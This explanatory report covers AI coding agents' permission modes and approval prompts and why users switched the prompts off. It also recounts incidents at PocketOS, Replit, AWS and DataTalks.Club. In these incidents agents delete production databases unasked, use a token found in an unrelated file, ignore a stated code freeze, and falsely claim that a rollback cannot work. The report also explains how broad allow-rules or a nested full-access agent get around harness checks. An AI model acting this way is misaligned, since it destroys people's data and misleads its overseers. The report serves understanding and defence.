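# AI agents with unchecked permissions in production, and the return of approval checks

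## What does an AI agent need permission for, and who gives it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. It uses tools such as a command line, a file editor, a database connection or an email account to change files, run programs and alter the systems a business depends on. Early coding agents needed a person's approval before each risky step. Many users later turned off the approval requests, and some agents then deleted live data or caused outages. Developers have since brought back some of these checks, but software now does much of the reviewing that people used to do.

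### The loop, the harness and the tool call

Two coding agents come up throughout this history: Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Each consists of a model and a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools and carries out its requests. Anthropic describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness, which supplies file access, command execution and the permission checks.

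A language model produces text and cannot run anything by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and what to do with it, such as the shell and the command `npm test` (a common way to run a project's tests). The harness, a separate program, reads the call, checks it against its rules, runs it and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle. Every action therefore passes through the harness before it happens, so an approval check can go there.

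Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test, then deploy". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks a request like the first half into six steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Deploying adds at least one more step, a command that sends the repaired code to production, the live systems that customers use. The developer didn't specify which file to edit or which command to deploy with, so the model chose both. The harness receives each call as a similar short piece of structured text, but reading a file changes nothing, the edit changes one file on one laptop, and the deploy changes what every customer gets.

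### Credentials, harness rules and instructions

People use the word "permission" for three different things here, and a good deal of trouble comes from mixing them up.

An agent's credentials and operating-system rights determine what it can do. An agent on a developer's machine normally runs as that developer, with access to the same files, programs and stored keys. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If the laptop holds a key that can deploy to production, the agent can deploy to production, because the server checks the key and not who or what typed the command. Often the agent inherits this access without anyone deciding to grant it. A sandbox (an isolated environment with limited files and network addresses) or a scoped credential (a key that allows only what one task needs) reduces the access it inherits.

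Harness rules decide which of those actions run immediately, which wait for an answer and which the harness refuses. In Claude Code, a user can write deny-rules, ask-rules and allow-rules for particular commands, and a permission mode decides anything the rules don't cover. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, deny-rules block in every mode, including the one that skips all prompts. The harness applies the mode before it checks allow-rules, so allow-rules have no effect in a mode that approves everything.

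The harness enforces these rules, but it matches commands only as written, so a rule may block less than the user intended. For example, a rule against one deploy command will not catch a script that contains the same command. Anthropic acknowledges that in one configuration the agent can run shell commands "in forms the rules don't match".

Instructions are the weakest of the three. A developer may write "don't deploy until I've looked" in the chat, or put it in `CLAUDE.md`, the project file that Claude Code shows the model in every session. Either way, the model reads it as text along with everything else. The model will usually comply, but if it doesn't, the instruction itself can't stop the call. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Claude Code also replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Claude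 Code's auto mode is a partial exception, because a second model reviews actions and treats a limit stated in the chat as a reason to block them. But that model finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so it also loses the limit if the summary omits it. Anthropic tells users to add a deny-rule if they need a guarantee.

Users cannot change Claude's permission mode by asking Claude in the chat, according to the September 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. They have to change it through the harness.

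Soldani (2026), in the independent manual *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, sorts the same controls into four layers because he counts sandboxing and operating-system isolation separately. Instructions are advisory, and the other three layers are enforced. He calls confusion between the layers the most common cause of loss of control, though this is only a practitioner's judgement. The layers are easy to confuse, and the first version of his handbook wrongly stated in two places that only two of the four were enforced. He corrected it in November.

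An agent's permission to use credentials comes from whoever issued the key or logged in on the machine. Several parties can set the harness rules. When a terminal session starts, Claude Code takes its mode from the launch command, then from a settings file, and if neither specifies one, it uses Anthropic's default. A company's administrators can set the mode centrally and can remove the most permissive mode altogether. Claude Code ignores the most permissive mode if it appears in a project's own settings files. Those files can travel with the code, so without this exception a developer who downloaded a stranger's project could lose the approval prompts without changing a setting.

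### Undoing an action, and how far it reaches

Whether an agent should ask before acting depends mostly on two properties of the action, one of which is reversibility. An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state without too much effort or expense. Editing a source file in Claude Code is reversible because Claude Code saves a copy before each edit, and the user can press Escape twice to go back. Deleting a live database that has no backup is irreversible. Anthropic states that Claude Code's saved copies cover only file changes, and that nothing equivalent exists for databases, outside services or deployments.

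An action's blast radius is how much damage it can do if it is wrong. The command `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything inside the folder that the variable `DIR` names. If `DIR` is set to a build folder, the command clears out temporary files, but if `DIR` is empty, the shell reads the target as `/*` and the command starts deleting from the root of the disk. The text of the command is the same in both cases, so a person or program that looks only at the text cannot tell how large the risk is.

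Whether an action can be undone is separate from how many people it affects. A bad deploy may be easy to roll back and still break the service for every customer in the meantime, while throwing away an afternoon's unsaved work is permanent but hurts one person. Reversibility also depends more on the environment than on the action, because backups can reduce an otherwise disastrous deletion to a nuisance.

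### Two ask-first designs

Claude Code and Codex both began by asking a person, but they put the question in different places.

In the mode it now labels Manual, Claude Code lets the agent read without approval but asks the user before most steps that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Manual was the default starting mode until a release in the summer of 2026. By late November, an automated approver had replaced it as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Unattended runs still start in Manual. Since nobody is there to answer, Claude Code refuses any call that would need approval unless the developer has arranged approval beforehand.

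Codex instead based permission on where the agent was acting. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* described an agent that freely reads and edits files and runs commands inside the current workspace, usually the project folder, with network access off. It stops for approval to edit files outside that folder or to run a command that needs the network. The operating system enforces these limits, blocking such actions unless they are approved.

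In Manual mode, the developer with the failing test must separately approve the test run, the edit, the second test run and the deploy. A stored allow-rule for `npm test` would remove the prompts for the two test runs. Codex would normally ask only before the deploy, because deploying needs the network. The developer is more likely to consider a single prompt carefully, but Codex can then make mistakes inside the project folder without asking, including ones that destroy work not yet committed to version control. OpenAI makes the folder that holds the project's version history read-only, which protects committed versions but not later changes, and advises users to commit often.

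Codex also asks for approval before it calls an outside service if that service labels the call as destructive. If the author of a deletion tool omits the label, calling the tool doesn't automatically trigger this request.

### From read-only to bypass

Both products now offer a range of modes. The table gives the Claude Code modes as Anthropic listed them in September 2026, adjusted for the November changes. The Codex names come from OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions page) and *Agent approvals & security*.

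| Mode | What runs without asking a person | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Plan | Reading; shell commands that the automated approver clears, where auto mode is available | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading | Prompt |
| Claude Code: Accept edits | Reading, file edits, and commands such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` inside the working folder | Prompt |
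| Claude Code: Don't ask | What Manual runs, plus calls the user approved in advance | Refusal |
| Claude Code: Auto | Routine reads and edits, plus whatever the automated approver clears | Block |
| Claude Code: Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Deny-rules still block; ask-rules and deletions of critical folders still prompt |
| Codex: Read-only | Reading | Prompt |
| Codex: Ask for approval | Reading, edits and routine commands inside the workspace | Prompt |
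| Codex: Auto-review | The same, plus requests that a reviewer model clears | Refusal |
| Codex: Full access | Everything, on any file and any network address | No sandbox and no prompts |

Some of the names are misleading. OpenAI used "Auto" for Codex's standard preset, in which a person answers the prompts at the boundary, while in Claude Code's auto mode a second model makes most of those decisions. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete files in the working folder.

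Codex has separate settings for the sandbox mode, which limits what commands can reach, and the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. OpenAI lists three common approval policies. With `untrusted`, the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set. With `on-request`, it asks before going beyond the sandbox, and with `never`, it doesn't ask. A user can combine `never` with a tight sandbox, so the agent works without asking but still cannot leave the folder. Full access combines `never` with no sandbox, and its command-line alias is `--yolo`.

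Claude Code's bypass mode skips most permission prompts. Anthropic recommends it only inside containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host computer. The first time a user starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what follows. Claude Code still prompts the user in a few cases, such as when the agent tries to delete the home directory. From version 2.1.311, users can turn off that prompt too, with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

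### What other deployed agents ask about

Coding tools are a small part of the market, and their practice of asking for permission first was never universal among agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Three command-line agents required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offered a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live.

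Perplexity's Comet browser was among the more permissive agents. It had no approval gates like those in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and it acted on its own once the user sent a request.

On the business platforms, a person is often involved only at the start. They lay out the workflow, choose the triggers and set the limits, and in effect approve in advance whatever the agent does when a new email or a changed database record sets it going. Staufer and colleagues found six products that ran this way with no human involvement during the task, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default when a customer creates an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval.

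These counts come from public documents and some correspondence with developers. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may have approval features that the researchers found no record of. Defaults have also changed since, as Claude Code's did. The figures are better evidence of what companies were willing to document at the end of 2025. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop a run, while four that acted autonomously had no documented way to do so. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

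## Why did users and companies switch the approval prompts off?

Users of coding agents switched the prompts off mainly because they kept interrupting work over steps that were usually harmless. But in business software, many companies gave their agents wide access at setup, so there was often no prompt to switch off.

### Bypass modes, saved answers and allow-rules

Claude Code users who are tired of approval prompts can start a session in bypass mode. A smaller step is to choose "don't ask again" when a prompt appears, which stops prompts for that kind of command. Users can also add an allow-rule to a settings file before any prompt appears.

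Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how common these habits were in June 2026, when Manual was still the default mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

These figures overlap and don't all measure the same thing. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a developer who opens ten sessions a day counts for more than one who opens two a week. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" for a command as harmless as `npm test`, so it overstates how many worked without checks. Anthropic also published the numbers to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, though probably no one else could have measured them.

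The scope of the allow-rules matters more than the number of people who had one. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node.js that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic calls the two kinds of rule "essentially equivalent in practice". It is not entirely clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly half of all active users had in effect allowed everything; in the second, the figure is closer to a quarter. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

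### Why allowing Python allows everything

The rule `Bash(python:*)` covers every shell command that begins with `python`. Take a developer who is tired of approving `python -m pytest`, which runs a project's tests. They add the rule, and the prompts about tests stop. But the agent can now run all of these without a prompt as well:

```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/dev/project')"
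python -c "import subprocess; subprocess.run(['./deploy.sh', 'production'])"
python cleanup.py
```

The `-c` option makes Python run the text after it as a program. The first command deletes the project folder. The second starts a deploy script, which would have triggered a prompt if the agent had called it directly. The third runs a file that the harness doesn't inspect and that the agent may have just written. A Python program can also read stored keys and send data over the network. A developer who only meant to approve a test run has therefore allowed the agent to do anything the developer could do.

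A rule for `python -m pytest` alone would be much narrower, but still not completely safe, because tests are code and the agent can edit them. Narrow rules also take upkeep. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, said his team kept lists of approved commands by hand, but the harness rejected piped commands, in which one program feeds its output to the next. Because an agent may write the same step a little differently each time, a narrow rule keeps failing to match and the prompt comes back, while a broad rule avoids these repeated prompts.

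OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`, but gives no percentage. In Codex, such a rule removes the prompt and also lets the matching command run outside the sandbox.

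One person at OpenAI had set `codex exec --yolo` to "always allow". That command starts a second Codex agent with full access, so the first agent could give the second any job that its own harness would have blocked.

Trębacz and colleagues describe two other responses to the restrictions. Some users switched to Full Access. Others kept the prompts but approved commands they didn't fully understand, because they lacked the expertise, were tired of reviewing, or both. The researchers attribute all of this to frustration with the default mode. Since this happened inside a company that builds these agents, ignorance of the technology probably doesn't fully explain it.

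### What the prompts cost

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the burden with a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. In manual mode, the 720 actions that did not stay inside the sandbox, about one in fourteen, would each have interrupted somebody. This ratio varies with the work and with how the user has set up the sandbox, so other teams would see more prompts or fewer. The actions that need approval are often mundane network calls or simple Python scripts. Anthropic likewise thinks most prompts in Claude Code, where users approved 97% of them, concerned safe, routine commands.

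An approval prompt takes a few seconds to answer if someone is watching the screen, but it can stall an agent for hours if nobody is there. Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. In the morning he had three pull requests, which are proposed code changes for colleagues to review. A single unanswered prompt early in the night could have held up all of that work. During the day he usually keeps three or four sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to, which would be hard if each one stopped every few minutes.

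Nuro's engineers hated monitoring approval prompts, but the company considered it too great a security and legal risk to let them skip permissions altogether. Zhou had begun building an alternative before Anthropic released one. His prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% or so and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to another folder.

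These engineers now run auto mode, in which a second model still checks the agent's actions. Their stories, which come from customers Anthropic picked, explain why people wanted the prompts gone, but they are not evidence that working with no checks went well.

Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that, among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This second figure is a vendor's correlation. Developers were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose auto mode may already have been the heavier users, or may have had work that suits long runs. Anthropic doesn't specify the comparison group or the period. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size, their quality or how many the team later had to undo.

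Even if the 25% figure is wrong, users have a real incentive to switch the prompts off, because an agent can't run unattended overnight if a person has to approve its actions. But some of the same enthusiasts go back to checking by hand when the stakes are higher. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each tool call himself. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for Zhou, he checks each comment before it goes out.

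### How practitioners decide what to allow

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked ordinary users how they decide, which customer stories can't show. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, most of them for 30 to 45 minutes, and then surveyed 115 others to see whether a larger group recognised the same patterns. They put the questions about permissions to 107 of the 115, leaving out people who had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

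Participants seldom worked out everything a command would do and instead relied on a few cues, such as whether the request fitted the task, how broad it was, how risky it looked and whether they had seen it before. Almost all survey respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent ran in a controlled or isolated environment. Most (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Of the respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root access, which is full administrative control of the machine.

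So people do set limits, but they may not read each request closely enough to apply them. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third interviewee said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and shipped the code without reading any of it.

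Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that software shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust. If a user clicked "allow" forty times because a deadline was close, a tool that learns from past answers may predict another "allow", but that prediction reflects the deadline rather than growing trust. The "don't ask again" button carries a similar risk, because a choice made in a hurry can stay in effect for a session or longer.

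Trust does play some part, according to the study's own data. Of the survey respondents, 57.0% were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watched the agent less closely after it had proved reliable. The sounder part of the argument seems to be that approvals given out of trust and out of boredom look the same in the record. The study can't show how much of the clicking comes from each, because it relies on self-reports, and people tend to report more care than they take. The participants were also volunteers, many of them from professional contacts and online forums, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented.

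Salerno and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which participants could set standing rules before the agent began, and chose "ask" for most of them. People may well want an agent to ask for approval even if they get tired of answering the prompts.

### Business agents that never had a prompt

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes agents that chain actions across several systems "while no single human explicitly approves each step". Somebody makes the important decision about a business agent earlier, when they connect it to a system and choose its credential, which may be a full-access token.

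The person who connects an agent to a company's systems may not realise how much access they are giving it. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security vendor BeyondTrust, explains in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, uses the creator's own credentials by default. If a sales manager whose account can change and delete orders builds an agent to look them up, the agent may be able to change and delete them too. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists agents shared with an entire organisation and agents that don't require users to sign in among the misconfigurations that security teams should look for. If the manager shares her agent with the whole organisation, a colleague who has no right to change an order might get the agent to change it using her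 rights.

Broad access also tends to outlast the reason for granting it. Oso's *How to prevent over permissioned agents* explains that teams use administrator keys in early testing because restrictions get in the way of a demonstration, and the keys are still there when the agent goes live. Narrowing the access later means defining the limits, writing the policies and accepting that the agent will sometimes fail. Oso sells authorisation software and gives no figures, but its explanation fits what companies want from agents. In a vendor survey covered by PPC Land's *Agentic AI is already in production*, 69.3% named faster response as a reason for adopting them, against 39.0% for lower costs. PPC Land adds that most such systems still have a person somewhere in the approval chain, but that person may approve the final email without having seen the preceding database calls.

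Opsin (2026), a company that sells software for monitoring and controlling business agents, announced in October that 93% of "misaligned tools" connected to agents had full, unrestricted access, and that "just 1 in 200" required human approval before acting. The 93% covers only tools that Opsin had judged misaligned at its own customers, and the 1 in 200 appears to cover the same tools. The announcement doesn't define "misaligned" or give the number of tools. If Opsin counts excessive access as a reason to call a tool misaligned, the 93% is partly true by definition. Opsin has nearly 20 enterprise customers, and it published the figures while announcing $21 million in new funding. The figures show that some companies have connected agents with full access and no approval step, but not how many companies have done so.

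An earlier report by Opsin (2026), from August, has a somewhat clearer sample, drawn from live business environments in eight industries between March 2025 and June 2026. When someone gave an agent more than the default settings, 60% of the time they allowed everything instead of choosing the permissions the task needed. This figure again excludes agents left on the defaults. Opsin also found that employees without an engineering background built 67% of the agents. If that holds more widely, many of the people choosing credentials have never had to think about what a token permits.

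### How many companies this concerns

In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents overall, and 31% of those at the larger organisations, reported scaling coding agents.

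Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* notes that the 40% figure for "scaling" refers to using agents in one or more business functions, not necessarily across the whole company. The figures for any single function are much lower. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

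McKinsey collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, 36% of them from people at the larger organisations. Respondents reported on their own employers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions against treating the survey as a count of all firms. A company that is scaling agents may have kept an approval step on every one of them, so the 40% measures how many large firms have to decide about permissions, not how many have dropped the checks.

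## What happened when agents damaged live systems?

Agents have deleted production databases, a developer's project files and a safety researcher's email, and one contributed to a roughly 13-hour interruption of an Amazon service. They used access already available to them, which was often broader than its owner knew. Most of the business data was eventually recovered, but in two cases only because the hosting company had a copy that its customer couldn't see.

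### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

There are two first-hand accounts of the deletion. The company's founder, Jer Crane (2026), wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours afterward, when the hosting provider, Railway, still couldn't say whether the data was recoverable. By the time Mahmoud Abdelwahab (2026) gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway had restored the data, so the loss Crane describes was temporary.

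The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which stores a service's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token for Railway's API, which lets programs control a Railway account. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he says he had no idea it could delete anything.

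The agent then sent one request with the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and carried out the request, as it would have for a deploy script. This deleted the production data on the volume and the backups that Railway listed for it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's API required no confirmation at any point. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but he doesn't say whether his team had set Cursor to run commands without an approval prompt. It is therefore unclear whether somebody had switched a prompt off, had approved the call without reading it, or was never shown one.

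Crane says that both PocketOS's project configuration and Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions that Cursor gives the model, told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked. He concludes that such rules are advisory and that the API and the token system have to enforce them. He also cites an earlier failure of a stronger control, Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent read-only. In December 2025, he writes, a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs despite orders to halt.

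### What PocketOS lost and got back

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, which got the firms working again but with large gaps in their data. He spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

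Crane believed the recent backups were gone for good. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he took this to mean they were stored with the data. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set any up, and that the agent's call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane couldn't see or use the disaster backups that weekend. Railway restored the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

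The same rescue may not work for other kinds of deletion. Another customer asked for the same help in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside the database had erased its contents. The reply called the two scenarios very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's API, and Railway keeps a snapshot for such deletions. If an agent logs into a database and empties it, the hosting company may have nothing comparable to restore.

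Before the incident, a volume that someone deleted in Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour recovery period and began delaying the deletion of backups.

Railway's documentation already described this gap. In antjanlaban's forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API call on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the API bypasses the 48-hour safeguard and quoted the documentation. Yet when Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, about the PocketOS deletion, Cooper answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The employee also told the April customer that the deletion was permanent, and no one in the thread reported a recovery.

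Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively root, with no way to limit it by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, the narrowest limited to a single environment of a single project, and says that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. But he concedes that Railway's setup page didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane's claim about environments. Crane does seem to be right that ordinary tokens couldn't be limited by operation, because none on the list could edit domains without also being able to delete a volume.

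In his post, Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says little about his own company's part, which was to leave a powerful token in a file on a machine where an agent worked. His quarrel with Railway didn't last. According to Tom's Hardware, his company and Railway began working together on Railway's tools almost as soon as the data was back.

### SaaStr and Replit: a freeze that was only an instruction

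Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it, a practice known as "vibe coding". Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's production database without having to look for a key. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

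Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) described as a designated "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing was to change. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent kept the same tools and access throughout. According to SaaStr, the product had no freeze setting, and enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". The company says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

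That access included live data. Replit used one database for both the version of the app under development and the version in use, and SaaStr says it had never occurred to the team that the two versions might share a database. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands. On a separate development database, those commands would have destroyed only test data.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. He told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

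On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a public post, reproduced by NDTV, and said it should never be possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases, with the agent working on the development one by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature had reached beta testing. The company also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so it would describe recovery options correctly, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything.

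Of these changes, the separate databases give the most protection, because they work even if the model ignores every instruction. They also seem to have lasted. According to a July 2026 copy of Replit's documentation, a published app gets its own production database. On Replit's current infrastructure, publishing creates this database automatically if the development database contains data. Users with an older type of database have to create it in the publishing settings. SaaStr was less impressed by the planning mode, which would have let Lemkin keep asking questions without risk during his freeze. It doubted that this was a real freeze.

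### The AWS interruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. The public learned of it two months later from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

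Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. Changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers made these changes without it. One senior employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon told the newspaper that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but they don't show whether it requested authorisation first or whether somebody had turned off its prompts.

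Amazon then published a rebuttal, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026). The company blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no figure to replace the 13 hours, and it didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

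Much of this argument is about what counts as the cause. The role gave Kiro permission to delete the environment, and Kiro chose deletion as the fix. As Amazon says, a person with the same role could have done the same, but that does not show that an engineer would have chosen to. "User error" fairly describes the access Kiro had, but it leaves out Kiro's choice to delete the environment.

Amazon's statements about a second incident are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times reported an earlier disruption that involved another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, according to three employees. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident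 happened outside what Amazon counts as AWS, but the company didn't explain.

### Did Amazon then require human review?

AWS's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, according to both the Financial Times report and Amazon's rebuttal. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. The wording also refers to access, not individual actions, so a colleague might approve an engineer's access once and never see the commands an agent later runs with it.

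A second dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's retail site, which had suffered several outages. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report about an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology. According to that report, junior and mid-level staff would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

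The two sides also disagree about how far AI contributed. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the managers' meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter, and someone deleted the phrase before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported a day later. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

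If Amazon's description is accurate, a person made the change that led to the retail incident and could already have refused to make it. In that case, the incident wasn't caused by an agent having too much access, and an approval prompt would have added little. The account of peer review at AWS comes from Amazon itself. Press reports describe a senior sign-off rule for retail engineers, but Amazon denies those reports.

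### DataTalks.Club: watching the agent wasn't enough

DataTalks.Club, a site that hosts online courses in data engineering, lost its production database to an AI agent while its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was at the keyboard. He even stopped the agent once. He describes the loss in a detailed post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026).

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. Claude had advised him to keep that site separate from the course platform, but he put them in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

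The deletion followed from a series of small steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
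4. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command removed everything on the list, including the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table had 1,943,200 rows. The automatic snapshots were deleted along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive AWS support plan to get a faster reply. Support staff found a snapshot that his console didn't show and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

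Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he didn't know that the state file had changed. The agent's explanation was reasonable but omitted this, and the command didn't show it either. He blames himself for letting an agent run Terraform and for relying on backups he had never tried to restore.

His remedies went further than those of most companies. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reads every plan and carries out every destructive action himself. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS and set up backups that Terraform doesn't control. A script now restores the database every night and checks that the copy works.

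### Deleted email and deleted files

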